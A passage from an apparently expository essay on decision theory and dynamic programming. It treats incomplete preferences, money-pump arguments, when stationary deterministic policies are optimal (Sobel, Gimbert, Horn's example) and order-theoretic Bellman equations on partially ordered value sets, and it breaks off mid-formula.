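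The agent that wanted a total close to (3.5, 20) shows how this helps. In the second state, conventional backward induction deletes (2, 20) in favor of (3, 1), although (2, 20) is better after a reward of (1, 0). A suitable relation for the second state deletes an option only if another is at least as good after every possible earlier reward. Here it deletes neither, so both go back to the first state, where the overall ranking correctly selects (2, 20). A more cautious relation keeps more options, and in the extreme case the agent has to list every plan.

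### A trade that ends in a loss

Choices made one after another can clash, just as choices in different branches did in the coin examples. Suppose A is better than A−, and B is incomparable to both. A might be an apple, A− the same apple with a small fee to pay, and B an orange. Swapping A for B is permissible on its own, and so is swapping B for A−, since neither swap gives up an item for a worse one. But an agent that starts with A and makes both swaps ends with A−, when it could have kept A.

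We can treat this as a two-step Markov decision process in which the state is the item the agent holds and only the final item matters. An agent with A− can only keep it. There are four deterministic stationary policies.

| Holding A | Holding B | Final item, starting with A | Final item, starting with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep | keep | A | B |
| keep | swap | A | A− |
| swap | keep | B | B |
| swap | swap | A− | A− |

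The policy that always swaps is not maximal from A, but the other three are maximal from every state. Randomizing at both A and B has the same problem as always swapping, because it leaves some chance of ending with A−, and by full independence, a plan that ends with A in those cases is strictly better.

From B, even the policy that always swaps is maximal, because an agent that starts with B has no way to get A. Whether the agent may swap B for A− therefore depends on how it came to hold B. If it gave up A, it must keep B, and if it started with B, it may do either. Knowing the step number isn't enough to decide, because an agent holding B at the second step might have started with either item. So a list of permitted actions for each state can't describe all the maximal plans. If the list allows both actions at A and both at B, it allows the bad sequence, and if it leaves out any of them,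 it excludes a maximal plan. An agent that fixes one of the first three policies in advance avoids this problem.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses this example to argue that rational preferences must be complete. The argument assumes that knowingly paying for something one could have kept for free is irrational, and that an irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice. It also assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. An agent holding B can no longer reach A, so by the last assumption its past makes no difference and it may swap B for A−. Gustafsson acknowledges that the agent need not make this swap. Someone hoping to profit from the agent may end up only giving it B in exchange for A.

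The last assumption is the one to dispute, since the acceptable choice at B depends on the past. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proposes a rule under which the agent picks, from the plans that are acceptable now, one that no other such plan strictly beat earlier. At B, swapping for A− fails this test if the agent began with A, because keeping A was then available and better. Petersen proves that agents following the rule avoid dominated sequences, both under certainty and in a broad class of problems with uncertainty. *There are no coherence theorems* also rejects the argument for completeness, saying that it depends on an assumption that is probably false.

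An agent can also commit to a plan at the start and carry it out regardless, which Kikuti and colleagues call being resolute. Huntley and Troffaes point out that only the agent's resolve then keeps it to the plan. Philosophers and economists often take it as evidence of incompleteness when a small change to A leaves it incomparable to B, but van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude in *Small amendment arguments* that such arguments need not show any obstacle to rational choice.

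### Filling the gaps

An agent can find a maximal plan without storing large sets if it first completes its preference ranking and then uses that same ranking throughout. Suppose a process has a fixed number of steps and finitely many observations and actions, and the agent's preference is a preorder with full independence on lotteries over complete histories. Then **some deterministic policy is maximal after every attainable history**, even when the alternatives include randomized policies.

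The proof requires an extension that preserves every strict preference. Petersen cites a result of Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura that a complete, transitive extension exists exactly when no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference. Backward induction also requires the extension to satisfy independence, which this result doesn't guarantee. In 1962 Robert Aumann proved that, with full independence and a mild continuity condition, some utility function gives every strictly better lottery a higher expected value and gives equal expected values to lotteries between which the agent is indifferent. Ranking lotteries by that expected value completes the preference. In a finite process, a direct argument works without the continuity condition.

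We can treat each lottery as a list of probabilities, one for each complete history, so that A − B is a list of differences. Under full independence, whether A ≽ B depends only on the direction of A − B. To see why, suppose A ≽ B and A′ − B′ = λ(A − B) for some λ > 0, and let w = 1/(1 + λ). Then wA′ + (1 − w)B and wB′ + (1 − w)A are the same lottery. Since A ≽ B, this lottery is at least as good as wB′ + (1 − w)B. Independence lets us remove the shared B, so A′ ≽ B′.

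A direction is good if moving a lottery in that direction gives one at least as good, and zero counts as good. The sum of two good directions is good, by the lemma about mixtures from the complete case. If two incomparable lotteries differ by x, then neither x nor −x is good. We can extend the ranking by counting x as good, along with every direction d + tx where d is good and t ≥ 0. The extended ranking is still a preorder with full independence.

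Adding x also keeps every strict preference. A strict preference in direction d could disappear only if −d became good, which would require −d = d′ + tx for some good direction d′ and some t > 0. Then −x = (d + d′)/t, which is a positive multiple of a sum of good directions, so −x would already have been good. This contradicts the choice of x.

The process has finitely many deterministic policies, which produce finitely many lotteries, so we can repeat this step until the enlarged ranking compares every pair of lotteries. Backward induction then yields a deterministic policy π that passes the one-step test of Colaço Carr and colleagues, so π is optimal under the enlarged ranking after every attainable history. If another policy were strictly better than π in the original ranking after some history, it would also be strictly better in the enlarged one, which would contradict π's optimality,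 so π is maximal.

In the trading example, the agent can complete its ranking by putting B above A, between A and A−, or below A−. These rankings lead respectively to the three good policies in the table, "swap, then keep", "always keep" and "keep A, but swap B". No completion leads to swapping at both states, because B would have to be at least as good as A, and A− at least as good as B, which would make A− at least as good as A. In the coin examples, the agent can complete its ranking by giving the two goods positive weights that add up to 1. If it used one set of weights after heads and another after tails, it could choose the dominated plan.

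Filling the gaps doesn't mean the agent had complete preferences all along. Petersen distinguishes the choice an agent makes from the choices its preferences require, using the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward one, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have picked the other.

### A set of utilities that must agree

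With a continuity condition, the preference itself has a simple numerical form. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, prove that there is then a set U of utility functions such that

A ≽ B exactly when, for every u in U, the expected value of u is at least as high under A as under B.

Two lotteries are incomparable when some utilities in the set favor the first and others the second. For the Pareto order on two goods, the set can consist of two utilities, one for the amount of each good. The theorem applies when the possible outcomes form a compact metric space, as any finite set does. Different sets of utilities may represent the same preference, but the set is unique up to a precisely defined equivalence.

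Continuity here means that if Aₙ ≽ Bₙ for every n, and the two sequences of lotteries approach A and B, then A ≽ B. It fails for an agent who considers one expected vector better than another only when it is higher in both components, and otherwise treats different vectors as incomparable. For this agent, (1, 1/n) is better than (0, 0) for every n, but the limit (1, 0) is incomparable to (0, 0). No set of utilities can represent this preference in the form above, because any utility that is at least as high at (1, 1/n) as at (0, 0) for every n must also be at least as high at (1, 0) as at (0, 0). The completion argument still applies, since it does not use continuity.

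Maximizing one utility from the set doesn't always give a maximal plan. A utility that counts only the first good ranks (3, 0) and (3, 1) equally, although (3, 1) is strictly better in the Pareto order. Giving both goods positive weight avoids this. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, characterizes the preferences that a compact set of continuous utilities can represent when each utility must preserve all strict preferences and indifferences. For these preferences, any utility in the set provides a suitable completion, so a plan that maximizes it is maximal.

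This method can miss options that are maximal among deterministic choices. With weight w on the first good, the options in the first coin example score 3w, 3(1 − w) and 1. One of the first two always scores at least 1.5, so (1, 1) never scores highest. Kikuti and colleagues draw a similar distinction for agents with several plausible probabilities. They call an action E-admissible if it maximizes expected utility under at least one of them, and show that a maximal action need not be E-admissible.

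A completed ranking also doesn't guarantee an optimal stationary policy. The agent that had to press the button matching an earlier light had complete preferences but still needed to remember the light's color. *Vector-Valued Dynamic Programming* (1983) shows that with vector returns, some maximal policy is stationary under certain monotonicity conditions.

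## Infinite horizons: when one repeated rule matches every other plan

A deadline can make the best action in a state change from one step to the next. In an endless process, an agent that returns to a state faces the same possible futures as before. If its preferences don't change with time either, an action that is right in that state now is arguably right on every visit.

Sobel's *Ordinal Dynamic Programming* (1975) extended Mitten's preference-order approach to infinite horizons. Under Sobel's axioms, an optimal policy exists if and only if some stationary policy is optimal. So if any plan is optimal, however much memory it uses, the agent can do equally well without memory. Celebratio Mathematica's catalog of David Blackwell's papers lists a 1970 forerunner, in which he proved that any dynamic program with an optimal policy has an optimal stationary policy.

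### Repeating the first rule

Such a theorem needs only a few assumptions. Let π be a policy that is optimal from every state, and let f be its first rule, which gives the action π takes in each state at the first step. Suppose for now that f is deterministic. Let fπ be the policy that follows f for one step and then starts π from its first step, and let fⁿπ be the policy that follows f for n steps before starting π.

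1. *fπ is at least as good as π.* Both policies begin with f. From the next state, fπ starts π again, while π continues with whatever it prescribes after that first step. Starting again is at least as good, because π is optimal from every state. This assumes that the agent ranks policies from a given state in the same way regardless of the past and the step number. By monotonicity, the comparison still holds when we put the first step back in front.
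2. *fⁿπ is at least as good as π, for every n.* Putting f in front of both sides of fπ ≽ π gives ffπ ≽ fπ, again by monotonicity. By transitivity, ffπ ≽ π, and we can repeat this as often as we like.
3. *Following f forever is at least as good as π.* This needs a limit condition: if fⁿπ ≽ π for every n, then following f forever is also at least as good as π.

Since π is optimal, following f forever is optimal too.

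With discounted rewards, the limit condition holds automatically. The policies fⁿπ and "f forever" agree for n steps, so if no reward exceeds M in size, their values differ by at most 2γⁿM/(1 − γ), which tends to zero as n grows.

Solan's process illustrates the argument. In it, D gives a reward of 5, and U gives a reward of 10 but leads to a state that gives 2 at every later step. When γ is exactly 5/8, always playing D and playing U immediately are both worth 13⅓. Playing D three times and then U is worth the same, so this time-dependent policy is also optimal. Following its first rule, D, and then restarting the policy gives D four times and then U. Each further restart delays U by another step, so in the limit the agent always plays D.

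The argument assumes that an optimal policy exists, so it doesn't need completeness. It fails for a policy that is only maximal. Suppose a process has one state and two actions, a and b, with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the agent compares discounted totals by the Pareto order, with γ = 1/2. Alternating between the actions, starting with a, gives (4/3, 2/3). Taking a once and then starting the alternation again gives (5/3, 1/3), which is incomparable to (4/3, 2/3), so the first step of the argument fails. Taking a forever gives (2, 0), which is maximal but also incomparable to alternating.

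If π randomizes at its first step, f is a randomized rule, and the argument gives a stationary policy that also randomizes. Under full independence, we can make this policy deterministic. Taking any one action and then following π is at most as good as π. If one of the actions that f might choose made this strictly worse than π, then fπ, a mixture over those actions, would be too, contradicting step 1. So we can replace the random choice with any action that f might choose, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

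One-way independence does not guarantee an optimal deterministic policy if the ranking is incomplete. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between two actions, finds them incomparable, and regards all lotteries between them as equally good and better than taking either action for certain. This ranking satisfies one-way independence. Every policy that randomizes is optimal, but no deterministic policy is.

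Sobel also shows that policy improvement, a standard way of computing a good stationary policy, produces better policies in the ordinal setting. The repeated-rule argument may explain why. If following a rule g for one step before switching to a stationary policy is better than using that policy from the start, then following g for two steps before switching is at least as good as following it for one, and so on. Under a limit condition, the improvement also holds when g is followed forever. In the discounted machine example, always running gently has a value of 2. Running hard for the first one, two or three steps raises this to 2.75, 2.94 and 3.08, approaching the 3.20 of always running hard.

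*Axioms and Examples Related to Ordinal Dynamic Programming* (Blair, 1981; published in 1984) generalizes several of Sobel's results. Its examples clarify how Sobel's 1975 treatment differs from a later one in a 1980 paper on ordinal sequential games. Fixed-point arguments can sometimes settle the separate question of whether an optimal policy exists.

### Taking both actions infinitely often

The limit condition can fail even when the agent's preferences are otherwise well behaved. In one example, the process has a single state and two actions, a and b. An infinite history scores 1 if it contains both actions infinitely often and 0 otherwise, and the agent ranks policies by expected score. This ranking is complete, satisfies full independence, and does not depend on the past or the step number.

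Alternating between a and b scores 1, so it is optimal. Its first rule is a. Taking a any finite number of times before starting to alternate also scores 1. But taking a forever or b forever scores 0, so neither deterministic stationary policy is optimal, even though every assumption in the argument except the limit condition holds.

However, choosing between a and b with a fair coin toss at each step is optimal. The probability of getting the same result k times in a row shrinks to zero as k grows, so after any step, the probability of never taking a again is zero, and the same is true of b. An agent can therefore act optimally by either randomizing or remembering its last action, and doesn't need to do both.

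Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, study an agent whose objective is to get a positive long-run average reward while satisfying a parity condition. A parity condition labels states or moves with whole numbers and requires the largest number that recurs infinitely often to be even. It can express requirements such as "visit the service station infinitely often". In every finite Markov decision process with this objective, some stationary randomized policy, which uses no memory, is optimal, but an optimal deterministic policy may need exponentially many memory states.

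A one-state process illustrates the difference. At each step the agent either works, for a reward of 1, or has a service, for a reward of −9. The goal is a positive average reward and infinitely many services. If the agent chooses a service with probability 1/20 at each step, its average reward is (19 − 9)/20, or 0.5. A deterministic policy with finite memory eventually repeats a cycle, which must include a service and therefore needs at least 11 steps for the average to be positive. If the reward for a service is −999,999, the cycle needs more than a million steps, although that reward has only six digits.

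Even randomization fails if the average is allowed to be zero. Suppose working pays nothing, a service costs 1, and the agent wants both an average of at least zero and infinitely many services. It can achieve both by having a service at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the average cost then tends to zero. Under a stationary policy, the agent either never has a service or has one with a fixed positive probability at each step, and the second option makes the average negative. Dantam and Mayr use the same pattern of increasingly rare costs to explain why this objective can require infinite memory.

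### A prize that one more try can ruin

Step 1 also requires that the agent's ranking of future plans not depend on the past. Gimbert and Zielonka (2016), in *Optimal deterministic stationary strategies in perfect-information stochastic games with global preferences*, report an example by Florian Horn in which this assumption fails. In the one state that offers a choice, the agent can idle or try. Trying produces a 1 or a 2 with equal probability and returns the agent to the same state. The agent's payoff is 1 if a 1 appears at least once and a 2 never does, and 0 otherwise.

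The best plan is to try exactly once and then idle, for an expected payoff of 1/2. Every stationary policy, randomized or not, has an expected payoff of 0, because the agent either never tries, and so never gets a 1, or tries with the same positive probability on every visit, and so eventually gets a 2. Once a 1 has appeared, starting the plan again would mean another try, which is worse than idling. If the state recorded whether the agent had already tried, the best plan would be stationary.

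### Interleaving two histories

The repeated-rule argument starts from an optimal policy. *Pure stationary optimal strategies in Markov decision processes* (Gimbert, 2007) gives a condition that guarantees the existence of an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. The condition applies to finite processes in which each transition has a label, such as a reward, and a bounded payoff function φ assigns a number to every infinite sequence of labels. The agent maximizes the expected value of φ.

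Gimbert requires φ to have two properties. It is prefix-independent if adding or removing a finite beginning never changes the payoff. It is submixing if interleaving two sequences never gives a higher payoff than the better of the two. Formally, if we cut the sequences into finite, non-empty blocks u₀, u₁, ... and v₀, v₁, ..., then

φ(u₀v₀u₁v₁...) ≤ max{φ(u₀u₁...), φ(v₀v₁...)}.

If φ has both properties, every finite process with this payoff has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every state.

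The long-run average reward qualifies if we define it as the upper limit of the running averages. The running average of an interleaved sequence is a weighted average of the two sequences' running averages, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. The highest and lowest rewards that recur infinitely often also qualify, as does a parity condition.

The agent that wanted both actions infinitely often has a prefix-independent payoff that is not submixing. The sequences aaa... and bbb... both score 0, but interleaving them gives abab..., which scores 1. The payoff in Horn's example is not prefix-independent, because a sequence with an early 2 fails whatever follows. It is submixing, because if an interleaved sequence contains a 1 and no 2, at least one of the original sequences contains a 1 and neither contains a 2.

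Gimbert's proof works by removing actions. The actions at a state s with at least two actions are divided into two groups, and each group gives a smaller process that keeps only those actions at s. Let v be the larger of the two values of s in these processes, where the value is the highest expected payoff that policies can reach or approach.

1. Suppose an infinite history returns to s infinitely often. Cut it at each visit to s and sort the pieces according to which group their first action belongs to. Joining the pieces of each kind gives a history in each smaller process, and the original history interleaves the two. By submixing, its payoff is no higher than the better of them. If there are only finitely many pieces of one kind, the original history eventually matches the other joined history, and prefix-independence makes their payoffs equal.
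2. For each smaller process, some policy makes any set of joined histories at least as likely as it was originally. In that process, a history that returns to s infinitely often has probability zero of paying more than v. Otherwise, by a 0–1 law, the agent would at some visit to s be almost certain to be on such a history. Since the beginning doesn't count, it could then expect more than v when starting from s.
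3. If a history stops returning to s, only what follows the last visit counts. The agent takes just one action at s in that part, so its expected payoff is again at most v.

The agent can therefore give up one group of actions at s without lowering the value of s. It also loses nothing when it starts from another state, because it can switch to a best policy of the smaller process when it first reaches s. If we repeat the removal until each state has one action left, we get a deterministic stationary policy.

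Gimbert's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Discounted rewards always allow an optimal deterministic stationary policy, even though they are not prefix-independent. Gimbert and Zielonka note that the long-run average is no longer submixing if we define it as the lower limit of the running averages. An optimal deterministic stationary policy still exists in this case. Under any deterministic stationary policy, the running averages converge with probability 1, so the policy that is best for the upper limit achieves the same value for the lower limit. No policy can do better for the lower limit than for the upper one, so this policy is optimal for the lower limit too.

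In *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional*, Gimbert and Kelmendi (2014) mention a necessary and sufficient condition that Zielonka found in 2010. The condition concerns optimal policies in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses which of several processes to advance. They consider this condition much harder to check than submixing, which depends only on the payoff function.

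New payoffs with both properties can be built from existing ones. For example, an agent can use a weighted average of the highest and lowest rewards that recur infinitely often. It can also aim to make errors as rare as possible and, if it makes only finitely many, maximize its peak performance.

Applying an increasing function to a payoff preserves both properties too, so an optimal deterministic stationary policy still exists. Gimbert adds that the original optimal policy remains optimal, but this can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose one action guarantees a long-run average of 1, and another gives an even chance of −1 or 4. The second has the higher expected average, but the first is better for an agent that cares only about the probability that the average is at least zero.

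Gimbert also conjectured that if a payoff always allows an optimal deterministic stationary policy when transitions are deterministic, it also does so when they are random. Horn's example refutes this. With deterministic transitions, an agent that wants a 1 and no 2 can take a shortest safe path to a 1 if one exists, and otherwise avoid every 2. This fixes one action per state. With random transitions, the agent may have to take a risk once and then stop taking it.

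### Interleaving with incomplete preferences

Gimbert and Zielonka allow the agent's preference to be any preorder, complete or not, on probability distributions over infinite reward sequences. They prove a transfer theorem for games in which two opponents take turns and see everything that happens. If optimal deterministic stationary policies exist in every one-player process, whether the player is maximizing or minimizing, they also exist in every two-player game. The theorem assumes the one-player result, and their interleaving condition for proving that result applies only to numerical payoffs. One of their examples of an incomplete preference, a form of overtaking, doesn't satisfy the assumption. The transfer also depends on the policies being deterministic. Dantam and Mayr construct a prefix-independent objective for which stationary randomized policies are optimal in every one-player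 process, but one player needs infinite memory in some two-player games.

With several payoffs, an optimal deterministic stationary policy may not exist even if each payoff separately satisfies Gimbert's condition. In the process with actions a and b, let the first payoff be 1 if a occurs infinitely often, and the second be 1 if b does. Each payoff is prefix-independent and submixing. Suppose the agent ranks policies by the Pareto order on the expected pair. Alternating a and b gives (1, 1), which is optimal, but the deterministic stationary policies give only (1, 0) and (0, 1).

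We could instead require that an interleaved history is never better than, or incomparable to, both of the histories it came from. This rules out the last example but doesn't ensure that an optimal policy exists. Suppose the first payoff is 1 if the agent eventually takes only a, and the second is 1 if it eventually takes only b. A history that takes both actions infinitely often gives (0, 0), so the requirement is met. But always taking a gives (1, 0) and always taking b gives (0, 1), and no policy is at least as good as both.

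A weaker result still holds if a weighted sum of the payoffs, with every weight positive, is prefix-independent and submixing. Gimbert's theorem then gives a deterministic stationary policy that maximizes the sum. Because the weights are positive, that policy is also maximal in the Pareto order, as with a fixed number of steps.

### When some steps count more than others

An agent may also care about a reward's position in the sequence without discounting it. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that assign a weight to every set of steps. The set of all steps has weight 1, and the combined weight of two sets with no steps in common is the sum of their weights. The agent values a policy by the weighted average of its expected rewards. In the paper's main case, each single step has weight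 zero, so the rewards in any finite number of steps don't affect a policy's value. The long-run average is a special case, where the odd-numbered steps, for example, have a total weight of 1/2.

One of their processes has three states. In the first, the agent chooses between T, which gives a reward of 1 now and 0 at the next step, and B, which gives 0 now and 1 at the next step. Either way, the agent then returns to the first state. If we number the steps from 1, the agent chooses at every odd step and gets a reward of 1 at either that step or the next.

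Suppose half of the weight falls on steps 1, 5, 9 and so on, and the other half on steps 4, 8, 12 and so on. Alternating between T and B, starting with T, collects a reward at all of these steps and is worth 1, the maximum. A stationary policy that chooses T with probability q has an expected reward of q at each step in the first set and 1 − q at each step in the second, so it is worth q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 for every q. The alternating policy is therefore deterministic and optimal, but no stationary policy is optimal, even with randomization.

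This breaks the assumption that the agent ranks future plans the same way at every step. The optimal policy begins with T. If the agent takes T and then restarts the policy, it chooses T at step 3 when it should choose B, and every later choice is wrong too. Restarting lowers the value from 1 to 0.

Flesch and colleagues restate a 2023 theorem by Neyman that rules out such cases. It requires the weights to satisfy the time value of money principle, under which one reward stream is at least as good as another if its running total is never lower. The example violates this principle because steps 3, 7, 11, ... have weight 0 while steps 4, 8, 12, ... have weight 1/2, even though rewards at the first set of steps always arrive earlier. When the principle holds and single steps have no weight, every finite process has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal for all such weightings at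 once. Any policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1 has this property.

Without the principle, there may be no optimal policy of any kind. Flesch and colleagues prove this for the same three-state process with a different weighting. It spreads half of the weight evenly over the odd steps and puts the other half on the even steps so that, for every n, the multiples of 2ⁿ carry all of that other half. By choosing B just before each multiple of 2ⁿ and T otherwise, the agent gets 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so a larger n is always better. But no policy gets 1, because to collect all of the even-step weight the agent must choose B at some positive share of its opportunities, and it then loses part of the odd-step weight.

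If all the weight falls on individual steps, as it does under discounting, a deterministic optimal policy exists that uses only the state and the step number. There may again be no optimal policy when an agent combines the two kinds of weighting. In another of their examples, half of the value comes from a discounted average with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and half from the long-run average. The agent can collect 1 at each step or, at any time, accept a single 0 to receive 3/2 at every later step. Switching at step n is worth 5/4 − 1/2ⁿ⁺², so waiting one more step before switching is always better. But never switching is worth only 1, which is less than switching at any step.

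## Fixed points on partially ordered values: conditions for a best stationary policy

The repeated-rule argument starts from an optimal policy, but an agent with incomplete preferences may not have one. Order theory gives conditions under which one exists even when policy values are only partially ordered.

Brown and Strauch (1964) anticipated this approach in *Dynamic Programming in Multiplicative Lattices*. They proved that optimal policies exist and that the principle of optimality holds for a class of problems whose values form a conditionally complete multiplicative lattice. A lattice is a partially ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. It is conditionally complete if every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound, and multiplicative if it also has a product compatible with the order.

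In *Dynamic Programs on Partially Ordered Sets*, Stachurski and Sargent (2025) assume less structure. They treat a dynamic program as a family of operators on a partially ordered set, one for each policy, and ask when some policy has the greatest value.

### Policies as operators

Let V be a set of possible values with a partial order, which is a preorder in which two different elements are never equally good. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an element v of V is a list with one number per state. We write v ≤ w if no number in v is higher than the corresponding number in w.

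Each stationary policy σ has a policy operator T_σ. It takes the values of continuing from each state and returns the values of following σ for one step and then continuing. For the machine with γ = 1/2, let w and r be the values assigned to the working and repair states. The operator for "always hard" maps (w, r) to (2 + w/4 + r/4, w/2).

The framework requires every policy operator to preserve order, so that v ≤ w implies T_σv ≤ T_σw. Backward induction required the same monotonicity condition. The value of σ, written v_σ, is the fixed point of T_σ. The operator leaves v_σ unchanged because following σ for one step and then forever is the same as following it forever. For "always hard", v_σ is (3.2, 1.6).

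A policy is optimal if its value is the greatest among the values of all policies in the family. The main theorem requires four more definitions.

- A policy σ is greedy for v if T_σv ≥ T_τv for every policy τ.
- The program is regular if every v in V has a greedy policy.
- The program is well-posed if every policy operator has exactly one fixed point.
- A well-posed program is downward stable if T_σv ≤ v always implies v_σ ≤ v, and upward stable if T_σv ≥ v always implies v_σ ≥ v. It is order stable if it is both.

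Downward stability means that if following σ for one step and then collecting v gives at most v, following σ forever also gives at most v. Upward stability resembles the limit condition in the repeated-rule argument. Discounted rewards satisfy both conditions when they are bounded. If T_σv ≤ v, then applying T_σ repeatedly keeps the results at or below v, and they approach v_σ, so v_σ ≤ v. The same argument with the inequalities reversed gives upward stability.

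The Bellman operator T maps v to the least upper bound of the elements T_σv, if it exists. When some σ is greedy for v, T_σv is the greatest of these elements, so Tv = T_σv. A solution to the Bellman equation is an element v with Tv = v.

### From a Bellman solution to an optimal policy

Suppose a program is regular, well-posed and downward stable, and its Bellman equation has a solution v̄. Stachurski and Sargent prove that v̄ is then the only solution and the greatest policy value, and that a policy is optimal exactly when it is greedy for v̄.

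1. By regularity, some policy σ is greedy for v̄, so T_σv̄ = Tv̄ = v̄. Since T_σ has only one fixed point, v̄ is the value of σ.
2. For any other policy τ, T_τv̄ ≤ Tv̄ = v̄. By downward stability, v_τ ≤ v̄. So σ is optimal.
3. The same reasoning applies to every solution of the Bellman equation, so each solution is the greatest policy value. A partially ordered set has at most one greatest element, so there is only one solution.
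4. Step 1 shows that any policy greedy for v̄ has value v̄ and is therefore optimal. Conversely, if σ is optimal, then v_σ = v̄, so T_σv̄ = v̄ = Tv̄, and σ is greedy for v̄.

The proof does not require values to be numbers or the order on V to be complete. The theorem compares only policies in the family, but under discounting, switching among them over time can do no better, because T_τv̄ ≤ v̄ at every step.

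Downward stability excludes programs in which a fixed point isn't a sensible long-run value. Suppose there is one state, the discount factor is 2 instead of a number below 1, and the agent chooses between rewards of −1 and −2. The two policies' operators map v to −1 + 2v and −2 + 2v, and their fixed points are 1 and 2. The first operator gives the higher result for every v, so the first policy is greedy and the Bellman solution is 1. The program is regular and well-posed, but solving the Bellman equation leads to the first policy even though the second has the higher fixed point.

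We still need the Bellman equation to have a solution. If there are finitely many policies, and the program is regular and order stable, Stachurski and Sargent obtain one by policy iteration. Take any policy σ₀ with value v₀, and let σ₁ be greedy for v₀. Then

v₀ = T_σ₀v₀ ≤ T_σ₁v₀,

so by upward stability the value v₁ of σ₁ is at least v₀. Repeating this gives values v₀ ≤ v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ ... Since there are finitely many policies, the values can't keep rising, so at some point the next value equals the current one. Call this value v. A greedy policy σ for v then has value v itself, so Tv = T_σv = v. The iteration has found a solution to the Bellman equation, and σ is optimal.

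The policy "always gentle" has value 2 when the machine is working and 1 when it is under repair. With these continuation values, running gently gives 2 and running hard gives 2.75, so the greedy policy is "always hard". Its values, 3.2 and 1.6, solve the Bellman equation, so the iteration stops.

With infinitely many policies, chain completeness of the value space V can guarantee that the Bellman equation has a solution. V is chain complete if it has a least and a greatest element and every chain (a subset in which any two elements are comparable) has a least upper bound. Every order-preserving map from such a set to itself has a fixed point. Regularity makes the Bellman operator such a map, so the Bellman equation has a solution. If the program is also well-posed, it is downward stable. When T_σv ≤ v, the operator T_σ maps the set of elements at or below v into itself, so it has a fixed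 point in that set. Since v_σ is the only fixed point of T_σ, it follows that v_σ ≤ v.

### Combining the best choices

An ordinary Markov decision process is regular, even though some policies are incomparable when compared state by state. Given any continuation values v, each action in a state leads to a single number, and with finitely many actions, there is a largest number. Choosing an action with the largest number in each state gives a policy that does at least as well as every other policy in every state, so it is greedy for v.

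This works because each state has an action that is at least as good as all the others, and a choice in one state doesn't restrict the choices in other states. Denardo's theorem about a policy that is optimal from all states at once depends on the same kind of combination.

The second property fails if the agent can't tell some states apart. Suppose two states have no transitions between them and γ is 1/2. Action a gives a reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, while action b does the opposite. An agent that recognizes the state can collect 1 at every step from either state, which gives values (2, 2). If it must take the same action in both, the two deterministic policies have values (2, 0) and (0, 2), and neither is optimal. Choosing a with probability q gives (2q, 2 − 2q), which is no better. The rewards here are ordinary numbers, so the failure comes only from the restriction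 on policies.

Stachurski and Sargent note that approximation can leave even a well-behaved process without an optimal stationary policy. This can happen when a program saves computation by replacing the exact values after each step with a simpler list. If the approximation preserves order, however, the problem remains regular. When T_σv ≥ T_τv for every τ, applying the approximation to both sides keeps the inequality, so σ is still greedy. Averaging the values of neighboring states preserves order. It also never increases the largest difference between two lists of values, so with discounting and finitely many policies, the approximate problem has an optimal policy.

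### An upper bound that no policy attains

When the values available in a state are incomparable, there may be no action that attains their least upper bound, and therefore no greedy policy. For example, in a single choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1) under the Pareto order, the least upper bound is (1, 1), which no policy attains, even by randomizing.

In an endless process, the Bellman equation can have a solution even though no optimal policy exists. Let the same two actions be available forever in a single state, with γ = 1/2. Their operators are

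T_a v = (1, 0) + v/2 and T_b v = (0, 1) + v/2.

For every v, these two results are incomparable, and the Bellman operator gives Tv = (1, 1) + v/2. The Bellman equation's only solution is therefore (2, 2). But the components of any policy's value add up to 2, even if the policy uses memory or randomizes, so no policy has value (2, 2).

This process satisfies every assumption of the theorem except regularity. We can take V to be the set of pairs with both components between 0 and 2, which is chain complete, so chain completeness does not make up for the lack of regularity. QuantEcon's *Abstract Decision Processes*, a book chapter on the same framework, distinguishes the least upper bound of the policy values from a greatest policy value, which may not exist even when the least upper bound does.

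Regularity is sufficient for the theorem but not necessary, since the proof uses a greedy policy only for v̄. Suppose an agent can stop for a reward of (1, 1), or continue to a second state that pays (1, 0) and ends the process. With γ = 1/2, continuing is worth (0.5, 0), so stopping is optimal. But if we assigned the second state a value of (4, 0), continuing would be worth (2, 0), which is incomparable to (1, 1). That assignment has no greedy policy, so the program isn't regular, even though an optimal policy exists. For an agent with vector rewards, incomparable choices therefore matter only if they occur at the solution of the Bellman equation.

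### Whole distributions of returns

An agent may want to compare the whole distribution of its discounted total reward, called the return, and not only its average. The value of a policy then assigns each state a probability distribution over returns. Under stochastic dominance, one distribution is at least as good as another if, for every amount x, it gives at least as high a probability of receiving x or more. Equivalently, the first distribution gives at least as much expected utility to every agent whose utility never falls as the return rises.

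Each policy still has an operator that preserves this order. It draws the next state, draws a return from that state's distribution, discounts that return and adds the current reward. QuantEcon shows that when rewards are bounded and discounted, the operator has exactly one fixed point, the distribution of returns under the policy. The program is also order stable, but it usually isn't regular, even with finitely many states and actions.

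Suppose one action gives 1 for certain and another gives 0 or 3 with equal probability, and both end the process. The safe action has a higher chance of giving at least 1, and the risky action has a higher chance of giving at least 3, so neither dominates the other. Their least upper bound is an even chance of 1 or 3, which matches the safe action's certainty of at least 1 and the risky action's 1/2 chance of at least 3. No policy produces that distribution, because any policy with a chance of 3 also has a chance of 0.

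In practice, QuantEcon explains, methods that track return distributions usually choose actions by the mean, which restores the ordinary numerical problem. Under this rule the risky action wins, by 1.5 to 1. A cautious agent could instead assign an uncertain continuation value X the number

−ln E[e^(−X)],

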